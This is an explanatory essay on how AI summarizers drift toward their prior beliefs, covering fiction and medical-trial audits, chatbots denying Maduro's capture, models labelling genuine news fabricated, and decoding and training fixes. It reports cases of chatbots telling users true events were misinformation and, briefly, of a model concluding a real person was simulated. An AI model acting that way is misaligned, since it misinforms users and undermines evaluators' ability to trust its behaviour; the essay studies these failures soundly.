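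Alessa and colleagues measured emphasis by splitting each source into thirds and using a program to score how similar the summary was to each part. In 5.9 percent of cases, the score for the beginning was at least 0.05 higher than for the middle. They treat this as a bias, but reviewers and interviewers often state the main point early, so a good summary might show the same pattern.

### Stories and novels

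Fiction leaves much of its meaning unstated, so readers have to rely more on what they expect. In *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), nine experienced writers judged AI summaries of 25 unpublished stories they had written. The writers knew what they had meant, and the models couldn't have memorized the stories. The writers rated 44 percent of GPT-4's summaries as fully faithful, 30 percent of Claude 2.1's and 8 percent of Llama-2-70B's. All three models are now outdated.

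The writers marked 104 faithfulness errors, 62 of which concerned what characters did or felt. In one story, the sentence "The cold settled into me" implies that the narrator dies on a mountain, but a summary said that the narrator decided to stay at the summit. In another, the narrator feels "warm in the cheeks" around a character named Arkady. Claude missed the attraction and read the scene as if everyone were heterosexual and monogamous. A different writer complained that a summary made assumptions from a "hypernormative interpretive framework".

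Of all the errors in the audits, these most resemble Bartlett's rationalization, because the summary replaces an unusual event with a conventional one. They also fit the Bayesian theory, in which the prior matters most when the evidence is weak, and a hint in a story is weak evidence. But Subbiah and colleagues didn't count how many errors made a story more conventional. Some errors instead came from trusting the text too much. One narrator claims to want a "small, normal life" and thinks a woman he has met is just like him, although the author gives readers reason to doubt him. GPT-4 reported as fact that the two shared a desire for a simple life.

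An automatic check might have missed most of these problems. Claude gave 85 percent of the summaries the top score for faithfulness, while the writers gave it to 27 percent.

In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 published novels with the plot summaries on Wikipedia. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model summarized every novel twice, once with the full text in its prompt and once with only the title and author. The second set shows roughly what a model would write from memory, which most audits don't measure.

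The researchers then used another model to match each sentence in a summary to the chapters it described. The table gives averages over all nine models for only the prompts without Wikipedia's writing guidelines. A negative skew means the summary concentrates on the later part of the novel.

| Summary | Sentences that match no chapter | Chapters left out | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9% | 22% | −0.06 |
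| Models with the full text | 5% | 27% | −0.18 |
| Models with only the title | 23% | 42% | −0.02 |

The models used the text, since far fewer of their sentences failed to match the novel when they had it. They also wrote too much about the endings when they had the text, but not when they had only the title and had to rely on memory. The excess comes from how models handle a long document rather than from what they remember of the plot.

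The study measures which chapters a summary covers but not whether it describes them correctly. The novels are in the public domain and probably in the training data, so a summary written partly from memory could still look faithful, as it could with unaltered news articles.

### Trials that found no benefit

Medical trials of new treatments that failed are a good place to look for drift, because researchers publish successes more readily than failures, and a model trained on their papers may expect treatments to work. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, used abstracts from 30 cancer trials that found no statistically significant benefit on their main outcomes. Each abstract had *spin*, wording that makes a treatment sound better than the results justify, and other researchers had written a matching version without it. In one pair, both versions gave the same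 figures for the main outcome, but the original concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective as" its comparator and the neutral version concluded that it was "not more effective". The abstracts hid the treatments' names, so a model couldn't rely on what it had learned about a particular drug.

Yun and colleagues had 22 models read abstracts with and without spin and rate how beneficial each treatment seemed, on a scale from 0 to 10. In an earlier study, human experts had rated treatments 0.71 points higher when the abstract had spin, and every model showed a larger difference. The models also wrote plain-language summaries of both versions, and three models rated the treatments from the summaries alone. They rated treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, depending on the rater, when the summarized abstract had spin, which was close to the difference for the abstracts themselves.

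The summaries therefore preserved the difference between the two versions. If the models had replaced disappointing results with the success they expected, the summaries of the neutral versions should have sounded almost as positive as those of the other versions. The study reports only the difference between the two kinds of summary, so a small positive shift in both could have gone unnoticed. The models date from 2024 or earlier. A faithful summary can mislead here because the abstract misrepresents the trial.

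Abstracts may also sound more certain than the papers they introduce. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. A model limited to the abstract by a journal's paywall may therefore overstate a finding even if it adds nothing of its own.

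*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* describes a few errors that look more like drift. Researchers had models sort cancer trials into positive and negative ones. OpenAI's o1 misread ten negative trials as positive when it saw only their conclusions. Two of these conclusions clearly identified which group of patients had done better, but o1 couldn't tell which group had received the new treatment, so it assumed it was the group that did better. This is a reasonable guess, and it shows how an expectation of success can fill a gap in the text. But this happened in only two trials, and o1 was sorting trials instead of summarizing them.

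*LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that Tang and colleagues found some summaries of medical evidence that overstated results and others that made them vaguer. Vaguer wording isn't always a fault. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) notes that a qualification can correct an exaggeration or preserve a real limitation, but it can also introduce doubts that aren't in the source.

Ratings of overall quality don't measure whether a summary keeps the direction of a result. A fluent summary that turned "no difference" into "some benefit" could still score well on readability. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain-Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, compared 18 summaries by people with 18 by ChatGPT-4o. *ReLay* (2026) cites the study as evidence that model summaries can match or occasionally beat human ones on readability,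 informativeness and adherence to guidelines.

An audit could test for drift if researchers first recorded the model's predictions. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes giving models the drug, disease and design of 200 to 500 completed trials, and asking how likely each trial was to succeed. The aim is to find out whether the predictions are too optimistic, but researchers could also use them to separate expected results from surprising ones. The trials would have to be newer than the models' training data.

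The same models would then summarize the trial reports, and human checkers would record the direction of each result in the report and in the summary. They could use the answer categories from *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), which are higher, lower, no difference, insufficient data and uncertain effect. If "no difference" in the report became a benefit in the summary mostly for trials the model had predicted would succeed, the model's prior would be the most likely cause.

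## News that contradicts what a chatbot learned in training

A language model's training text stops at a date known as its *knowledge cutoff*. Later news may contradict what the model learned, so real articles can be used to test it without inventing or editing any. Cheang and colleagues used such articles to test older summarizers, which sometimes gave politicians their former titles. More recent cases come from people using chatbots, but journalists and users noticed most of them one at a time and often couldn't see what the chatbot had read before it answered.

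### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why this had happened. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It blamed the "confusion" on sensational headlines, misinformation on social media and people mistaking sanctions or rhetoric for military action, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity answered that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Gemini didn't make this mistake.

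Bartlett's readers also found ordinary explanations for things that puzzled them. But they had read the story, whereas ChatGPT and Perplexity may not have retrieved any news about the capture. A user who is told that Maduro is still president can't know whether the chatbot failed to retrieve the news or something else went wrong.

| What the chatbot does | Drift in a summary? |
|---|---|
| Answers from memory without searching | No, because it has no source to summarize |
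| Finds an old article and reports it accurately | No, because the answer agrees with its source |
| Reads a current article and openly rejects it | Not in the strict sense, because the user can see the disagreement |
| Reads a current article and silently changes what it reports | Yes |

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for its version of ChatGPT. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When they asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that ChatGPT had probably searched for them but not for WIRED. Searching takes time and computing power, and the automatic system that decides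 when to search can skip it even when the model's training isn't enough to answer the question.

Marcus, however, suspected that OpenAI had patched this particular problem, because ChatGPT got the question right when he tried it a couple of hours after the first reports. If so, the correct answer on January 5 is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles surprising news when its errors haven't been publicized. In *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a conversation published on a personal blog in April 2026, ChatGPT apparently still disputed the capture. It's only one conversation, but it suggests that any patch was incomplete.

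Perplexity's mistake may have had another cause. A spokesperson told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent less computing power on it, so the answer could have relied on old data. According to CJR, something about the question's wording or context triggered the flag. If the question was flagged because it sounded unlikely, expectations affected the answer before the chatbot had any source to summarize. In that case, the system would spend less computing power on questions about more surprising events.

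None of these accounts shows that ChatGPT or Perplexity had a current report in its prompt when it denied the capture. The best-supported explanation for ChatGPT's denial is that it didn't search. Perplexity may have accurately reported an old article. The case shows that chatbots can dismiss real news as misinformation, but it isn't evidence of drift in a summary.

Doubting the premise of a question can also be the right response. In 2026, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled it that June, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin had blamed Ukraine. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught the falsehood.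 *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the false claims across the test, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot that accepted every surprising premise would have passed WIRED's test but failed this one, so a chatbot has to check current reporting to pass both.

### Outdated facts in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated a much larger test with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They checked whether the facts were right, the sources were sound, opinion was distinct from fact and the answer gave enough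 context.

The EBU–BBC study found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of AI assistants' answers about news. About a third of the answers had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major inaccuracies, including invented or outdated information. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that Jens Stoltenberg was still named as NATO's secretary general after Mark Rutte had taken over.

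These errors match what was true when the models were trained, as we would expect from drift. But a chatbot that didn't search, or that found an old web page, would make the same mistakes. The headline figures don't separate these cases from answers that contradicted a current article. The 45 percent also includes many faults unrelated to prior beliefs, such as missing sources, so it doesn't measure how often drift occurs.

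An example from the BBC's earlier round, published in February 2025, is harder to explain as outdated knowledge. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* reports that Gemini claimed the UK's National Health Service advises against vaping, but the service recommends e-cigarettes to people who want to quit smoking. Training might well give a model a prior that health services oppose vaping, which could explain the error. Gemini could also have applied advice for nonsmokers to everyone.

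In the first phase of a more recent project, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But models sometimes presented outdated information as current, or didn't recognize that a policy or figure had changed. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

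Asking the same question every day helps separate a chatbot's stable beliefs from chance errors. If it is wrong one day and right the next, a fixed belief in its weights can't be the whole explanation. It may have searched on only one of those days, found different pages or picked different words. The broadcasters haven't settled the matter with newer figures. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still relying on the October 2025 results at a United Nations side event in July 2026.

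### Real reports that models call fake

Some models have rejected true news that was in their prompts. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet access at first. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, it replied that they were fabricated. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes him as writing that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and apologized.

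Gemini clearly had sources and rejected them, but it did so openly, in an argument rather than a summary. Some suspicion was also reasonable, because users can paste a fake article into a chat much more easily than they can fake a whole set of search results. People are more likely to post a strange exchange like this than an ordinary one, so it doesn't show how often models reject real articles.

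Search results didn't always remove the suspicion. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post, quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning before it answered several questions about current events. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model found news from 2026 that mentioned a second Trump term and called this "alternate reality or satire" in its reasoning. In another case, it decided that the results were "almost certainly simulated" but planned to answer as if they were real. It answered the question about the department correctly, and the post reports that its final answers were nearly always correct.

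The model's reasoning rejected the news, but its answer reported it faithfully, so a summary can be accurate even when the model treats its source as fiction. However, the doubt sometimes affects the answer. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini considered whether the user wanted a forecast written as news, which could lead it to mix predictions with reports.

Tests with many articles better show how common such doubts are. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed four models short news passages from 2026, one at a time, and asked whether each was fabricated. One in five passages was invented. The models knew nothing about the period, having answered "unknown" to about 20 questions on events from 2026.

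| Model | Genuine passages called fabricated | Invented articles called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 20% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 100% |
| All four | 46% | 98% |

About two-thirds of the passages that the models called fabricated were genuine, because genuine passages were four times as common as fabricated ones. The models were good at judging which passages were more likely to be fabricated, but they were too ready to call a passage fabricated. When told that exactly one passage in a set of five was fabricated, they picked the right one 94 percent of the time.

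The question itself may have encouraged this, since asking whether something is fake suggests that it might be. In a separate task, three of the models used the articles to make forecasts and explained their answers. One of the three, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then classified all the explanations, and it marked only about 6 percent as questioning even the invented event. A request for a summary, like a request for a forecast, doesn't ask the model to check whether the news is true, so the 46 percent probably overstates how often a model would question the news in an ordinary summary. Zhang and Stadie also didn't run the same check on genuine news from before the cutoff, so it isn't clear how much of the suspicion arose because the news was new to the models.

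Models can misjudge older news as fake too. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, had four models judge genuine articles from a collection assembled by 2020. DeepSeek-V3.2 called entertainment stories fake 10.1 percentage points more often than hard news, and GPT-5.2 did so 8.8 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the entertainment stories in a more sober style changed the results only slightly and inconsistently, so the wording can't fully explain the gap. In the errors Lai examined, models often treated claims about private lives as unverifiable, or entertainment journalism as less trustworthy in general.

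These models may have been biased against a type of story without rating any particular event as unlikely. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) describes a more direct case, in which a model classed a video of a real construction accident as fake because it rated the injury, a steel bar impaling someone, "highly improbable". Another model in the study searched for evidence and classed the event as invented when it found no results, although local outlets might have described it in different words. The same reasoning would cause problems with breaking news, which few outlets have covered yet.

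More evidence doesn't help correct a model that treats it as a sign of deception. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports experiments in which Claude Mythos 5 concluded in every run that a real person was simulated. One reason it gave was that independent websites agreed on the date.

### Two accounts of WIRED's article

The closest thing to drift in the Maduro case appeared in retellings of WIRED's article. Its headline, "The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees", clearly presented the capture as real. But The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* said WIRED had tested the chatbots with "a fabricated scenario", and the blog post *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026) described the capture as a "Fictional Crisis" and WIRED's question as hypothetical.

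Both accounts presented a real event as WIRED's invention. This reversed the point of the article, because WIRED reported ChatGPT's denial as an error, but the denial would be correct if the capture were fictional. If language models wrote these accounts with the article in their prompts, the models drifted in the strictest sense. But nobody has confirmed that models wrote them, and a hurried person could have made the same mistake.

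Even if models did write these summaries, they could have called Maduro's capture fictional for reasons unrelated to what they had learned about Venezuela. Journalists often test chatbots with false claims, as NPR and NewsGuard did, so when an article reports that a chatbot rejected a claim, the chatbot was usually right. A summarizer that followed this pattern could have described the capture as fictional even if nothing in its training made the capture seem unlikely.

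## What makes a summary follow its source, and whether it always should

If a model's prior causes errors in its summaries, weakening the prior should reduce them. Methods for making models follow their sources can therefore help test what causes drift. But a method that weakens the prior usually changes something else too, such as how much the model copies from the source, so a drop in errors may have another cause. Researchers have also tested most of these methods on question answering rather than summarization.

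### Subtracting what the model expected

The most direct method is *context-aware decoding*, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*. For each word it writes, the model makes two predictions, one with the document in the prompt and one without. The second prediction shows what the model expects from the request and the words so far. The method then favors words that the document made more likely:

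new score = P(word | source) × [P(word | source) / P(word | no source)]^α

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and at 0 nothing changes. Dividing the scores by their total turns them back into probabilities.

Suppose a model is summarizing the invented vitamin report, in which more people died in the vitamin group. It has written "The vitamin" and must now generate the next word.

| Next word (invented numbers) | With the report | Without it | Corrected, α = 0.5 | Corrected, α = 1 |
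|---|---|---|---|---|
| "raises" | 45% | 5% | 76% | 93% |
| "lowers" | 50% | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| Any other word | 5% | 10% | 2% | under 1% |

Even when the model is given the report, its prior keeps "lowers" slightly more likely than "raises". But the report made "raises" nine times as likely as before, so with α at 0.5 its score triples (the square root of 9), while the score for "lowers" falls.

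Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries and tested eight models, all now outdated. With the correction, every model scored higher on an automatic check of factual consistency. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) and *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) later repeated the test with newer models. The table gives faithfulness scores out of 100 before and after the correction. Shi and colleagues used a different automatic check from the two later studies, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

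| Study and model | CNN and Daily Mail articles | BBC articles | One topic from a dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, LLaMA 30B | 76.8 → 87.8 | 47.7 → 66.4 | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3 70B | 91.4 → 91.0 | 85.3 → 84.3 | 76.7 → 83.9 |
| Ma and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 91.5 → 76.9 | 77.7 → 67.0 | 43.7 → 50.3 |

The large gains in the first row may have little to do with the prior. Shi and colleagues had their models pick words at random according to their probabilities, so the models sometimes picked improbable words. The correction makes many such words rarer (in the invented example, other words fall from 5 to 2 percent), which would reduce random slips as well as drift. The models in the other two studies always picked the most probable word. Compared with that method alone, the correction didn't help with news articles, and it made the smaller model considerably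 worse.

It did help with dialogues such as council meetings. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the score rose by 12 points when the requested topic was a side issue in the meeting and by 6 when it was a main one. A transcript contains little about a side issue, so the model probably filled the gap with what such meetings usually discuss. If so, the prior led the model to invent additions, which is different from reversing a claim.

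None of the three studies had models summarize documents that contradicted what they had learned, so they don't test the correction on drift in the strict sense. Shi and colleagues did test it on questions about altered passages, where it raised LLaMA 30B's accuracy from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. Larger models gained more from the correction on altered passages, but the gain on news summaries was about the same at every size. Larger models remember more, so we would expect this if memory caused many of the wrong answers but few of the faults in the summaries.

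### The cost when the source and the model agree

Context-aware decoding can lower accuracy when a document doesn't contradict what the model believes, and most documents don't. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on passages edited to contradict the usual answer and on passages edited to match the model's own answer. With α set to 1, context-aware decoding raised accuracy on the first kind from 51.6 to 79.6 percent and lowered it on the second from 88.2 to 64.0 percent. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 46 percent of passages contradict the model.

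The correction does harm when the document gives a small probability to a word the model would otherwise almost never write. Suppose the model gives "lowers" a probability of 90 percent with the report and 85 percent without it. Another word has a probability of 2 percent with the report and 0.05 percent without it, perhaps because it appears in the text. The report has made that word 40 times as likely, and with α at 1 the correction raises its probability to about 45 percent. In one of Wang's examples, the corrected model was asked how many steps the CN Tower has and answered with the name of a man who had once climbed them quickly.

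Wang and colleagues' method, AdaCAD, sets α separately for each word, so that the correction is stronger when the two predictions differ more. On the same questions, it gained 11 points when the passage contradicted the model and lost 2 when the passage agreed with the model. It also gave the 70-billion-parameter model its best faithfulness scores on all three summary collections, although the gain on BBC articles was only half a point.

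In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) confirmed the trade-off on six newer models, again using questions. Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on passages that contradicted common knowledge and lost 2.1 on ordinary ones. Their own method, which makes separate corrections for the passage and for the instruction to use it, gained 7.2 points on the contradictory passages and 0.8 on the ordinary ones.

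Another approach is to correct only the words that matter. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, estimate the conflict at each word from three signals:

- how much the document changes the model's next-word probabilities
- how much it changes the model's internal activity across all layers
- how much the prediction shifts between the middle layer and the last

The correction was more than three times as strong on words belonging to the answer as on function words such as "the". On altered passages, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer 70 percent of the time without correction, 82 percent with context-aware decoding and 88 percent with FIDES. The tests covered only questions about a single English document with a changed fact. The idea might carry over to summaries, because they too have only a few contested words, but Yu and colleagues didn't test that.

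Ma and colleagues examined the model's layers and found that in 282 of 500 questions involving a conflict, the right answer ranked first at some layer, but the model gave a different one. Their method, CoRect, finds a word that the document supports and cancels the output of any feed-forward layer that works against that word. With Llama 3 8B, it raised faithfulness from 77.7 to 83.3 on BBC articles and from 43.7 to 69.5 on dialogues. These are among the few gains shown on summaries, but they were measured with an automatic score on ordinary documents.

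All these methods need at least two predictions per word, which roughly doubles the computation. FIDES adds another 8 to 11 percent. They also need the model's probabilities or internal activity, which companies often don't expose. A developer could therefore build them into a chatbot, but most users couldn't apply them.

### Asking what the author believes

Any user can try changing the prompt. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present the document as somebody's statement and ask for that person's opinion. For example, a user would write that Bob said the trial found more deaths in the vitamin group, then ask what Bob thinks the vitamin does, rather than whether it lowers mortality. The model can't tell what Bob thinks from memorized facts about vitamins, so it has to consult the text.

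In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this prompt with three small models on four sets of questions. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, by 2.6 points on average. They then sorted the errors on two of the question sets, where the passages contradicted what models know.

| Share of answers, by question set | Repeats the memorized answer | Misreads the passage | Both errors together |
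|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 13.6% / 16.4% | 5.2% / 7.1% | 18.8% / 23.5% |
| Prompt for faithfulness | 9.0% / 9.0% | 6.4% / 14.1% | 15.4% / 23.1% |
| Corrected word probabilities | 7.3% / 9.0% | 14.3% / 16.4% | 21.6% / 25.4% |

Weakening the prior made memorized answers rarer, which shows that the prior did influence the answers. But the total number of errors barely fell, and under the stronger correction it rose. For some of these questions, the model may not have found the answer in the passage and so answered from memory. With the prior weakened, it picked something else from the text instead. If a summarizer had the same weakness, this kind of correction would lead to fewer errors that match its expectations but more errors of other kinds.

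FaithfulRAG has the model write out its prior as a list of facts about the question, rather than suppress it. A program finds the parts of the passage closest to those facts, and the model compares the two before answering. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points on the four question sets, and both kinds of error became rarer. The model also did slightly better on passages that didn't contradict its prior. The method requires three extra pieces of writing before each answer, and again the tests covered only question answering.

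Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not have this effect. It averaged 64.8 percent on the four sets, slightly below the 67.0 percent the same model scored with no special method. This agrees with Zahraei and colleagues, who found that reasoning first often made summaries of unwelcome claims less faithful. The useful step may be comparing the belief with the text rather than reasoning for longer.

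Lee and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by replacing one to answer from the passage with one to ignore it and use the model's own knowledge. For passages that contradicted the model, this changed the odds of the passage's answer over the memorized one by a factor of about 4 in one model and more than 4,000 in another. Replacing the passage had a larger effect. So a model can answer from memory partly because of how it interprets the task, which would also apply to a vague request for a summary. But these two instructions are opposites, and small changes in wording can backfire, as Peters and Chin-Yee found when they asked for accuracy in science summaries.

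### Training models to prefer the source

Developers can also train a model to follow its source. Bi, Huang and colleagues' *Context-DPO* (2024) does this with direct preference optimization, using pairs of answers to questions about altered passages. The preferred answer reasons from the passage to its false conclusion, and the rejected one, which they call "stubborn", gives the real fact. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and its training tasks include passages that contradict common sense.

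The training examples matter more than the training method. Context-DPO uses pairs that reward a model for repeating false claims. When Tulu-3's developers used the same method with other examples, silent reversals of harmful claims became far more common.

Both training methods use questions, but *AdvSumm* tests its training on summaries. It repeats Ladhak's experiment, in which BART inferred people's nationalities from their names. BART turns an article into a long list of numbers, then writes the summary from them. During training, AdvSumm nudges those numbers in the direction that makes the correct summary least likely, and trains the model to write the correct summary anyway. This is meant to keep the model's output from changing much when a single cue, such as a name, changes.

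| | Wrong nationality, all names | Wrong nationality, Asian names | Overlap with human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 5.6% | 13.4% | 43.5 |
| BART, with reworded articles added to training | 4.0% | 8.7% | 41.9 |
| BART with AdvSumm | 1.8% | 4.4% | 40.0 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 40.0 |
| Flan-T5 with AdvSumm | 0.7% | 2.3% | 37.9 |

AdvSumm removed about two-thirds of BART's errors. It also reduced the overlap with the human-written summaries, which may partly be a benefit, because the human-written summaries in this BBC collection often contain facts missing from the article. AdvSumm made almost no difference to Flan-T5, which its developers had trained to follow a wide range of instructions and which already made few such errors.

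The study doesn't show that AdvSumm weakened the association between names and countries. BART may have copied more from the source, which Ladhak and colleagues had already linked to fewer errors of this kind. The training also didn't stop BART-style models from adding familiar details. One summary of a church shooting described the gunman as "wounding three others", a detail that wasn't in the article. AdvSumm also works only with models that read and write in separate stages, which most current chatbots don't do.

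### The source or the truth

These methods assume that a summary should follow its source. Not everyone agrees, and Dong and colleagues put the choice in the title of a 2022 paper, *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*

Someone who asks what a report found wants to know what it found, including its mistakes, which is one reason for a summary to follow its source. A reader who wants the truth also needs a faithful summary, because otherwise the same expectation counts twice, once in the summary and once in the reader's own judgment. In the vitamin example, giving equal weight to the trial's 12 percent rise in deaths and to an expectation of no effect led to an estimate of 6 percent. If the summarizer reports 6 percent as the trial's result, a reader who weighs it equally against the same expectation will arrive at 3 percent. Across many summaries, this would understate surprising results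 before readers could assess them.

A model's knowledge is also a poor standard for correcting recent documents. Even researchers' reference answers go out of date. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) reports that 240 of the 1,000 questions checked in Natural Questions, a popular test set, needed new reference answers, mostly because the old ones were outdated. A summarizer that put truth ahead of its source would have made similar mistakes, like the models that kept calling Biden vice president.

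But a model that follows any text will also repeat its errors, including dangerous ones such as a wrong drug dose. Yu and colleagues warn that FIDES can faithfully follow wrong or deliberately altered evidence. GPT-4o's answers in ClashEval showed that a model can do this without any special method.

Documents can mislead a model even when they aren't false. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) took questions that models answered correctly from memory and added related passages that didn't contain the answer. All five models, including GPT-5.2, then got some of the questions wrong. When asked when the United States normalized relations with China, which was January 1, 1979, one model answered "1978" because the passage mentioned an announcement that year. Tao and Agrawal's remedy is to use the model's answer from memory when the passage barely changes its prediction.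 That is sensible for questions, but it doesn't carry over to summaries, which can't be written without the document.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the user asked for. Someone who asks what the highest safe dose is is asking for the correct dose, while someone who asks for a summary of a leaflet is asking for the dose the leaflet gives. The hard cases fall between the two, such as the AI summaries above search results, which are called summaries but which people read as answers.

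Some researchers who put more weight on truth would accept only limited departures from the source. Maynez and colleagues argue that a summary may contain outside information if it improves the summary and is factual with respect to both the document and background knowledge. Cao and colleagues went further and trained a summarizer with a reward for factual output, using a program that separates true additions from false ones. Under Maynez's rule, a summary could add Mr Juncker's first name and office, but not the claim that the vitamin lowers mortality, even if that were true, because that would contradict the report. The two sides are therefore closer on silent reversals than their general principles suggest.

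### Reporting the claim and flagging the doubt

A summary can also report a claim as the source's and put any doubt in a separate note. Human editors do something similar when they leave an apparent mistake in a quotation and mark it "sic". If a leaflet misprinted a 30 mg dose as 300 mg, a silent correction in the summary would hide the error from the person who could fix it, while a note would make it visible.

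*Cited but Unused* found that some models already do this when they answer questions. *Rethinking All Evidence* builds such a note into CARE-RAG, its method for answering questions from retrieved documents. The model first writes down its own beliefs, and a smaller model compares them with the documents and explains any conflict. The main model then sees the explanation when it answers. Leaving out this step lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.7 points, depending on the model and the questions. But the reader doesn't see the note, and the scores measure right answers, not faithful reporting.

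The first drawback of adding a note is length. "The vitamin raised mortality" is four words long, and "Note: most earlier trials found no harm" adds seven. The extra words hardly matter in a full page, but in a one-line summary or a list with a fixed number of points, the note may take the place of another finding.

False alarms are likely to be the bigger problem. Zhang and Stadie's four models labeled 98 percent of invented news passages as fabricated, but also 46 percent of genuine ones. If 20 documents in 1,000 made a false central claim, a summarizer with those rates would flag about 20 false claims and 451 true ones. Only one flag in 24 would be right, and readers would soon ignore the flags. Those rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary summaries, but even a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce 49 false alarms for every 20 correct flags.

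False alarms would also fall mainly on surprising claims, the ones most at risk of drift. A careful note, such as one that reports what earlier trials found, does less damage than a verdict that the claim is false. But it can still lead a reader to discount a sound result merely because the model didn't expect it. The note may also be lost if another program condenses the summary. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, hedged statements usually disappeared within a few steps.

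Matched documents could measure these drawbacks, but only if some of the claims that models reject are true. In the pairs that Zahraei and colleagues wrote, the rejected claims were mostly false, so flagging them would usually have been correct. Researchers could use findings that were published after a model's training and contradict its predictions. These would show how often the model casts doubt on a result that is merely surprising.
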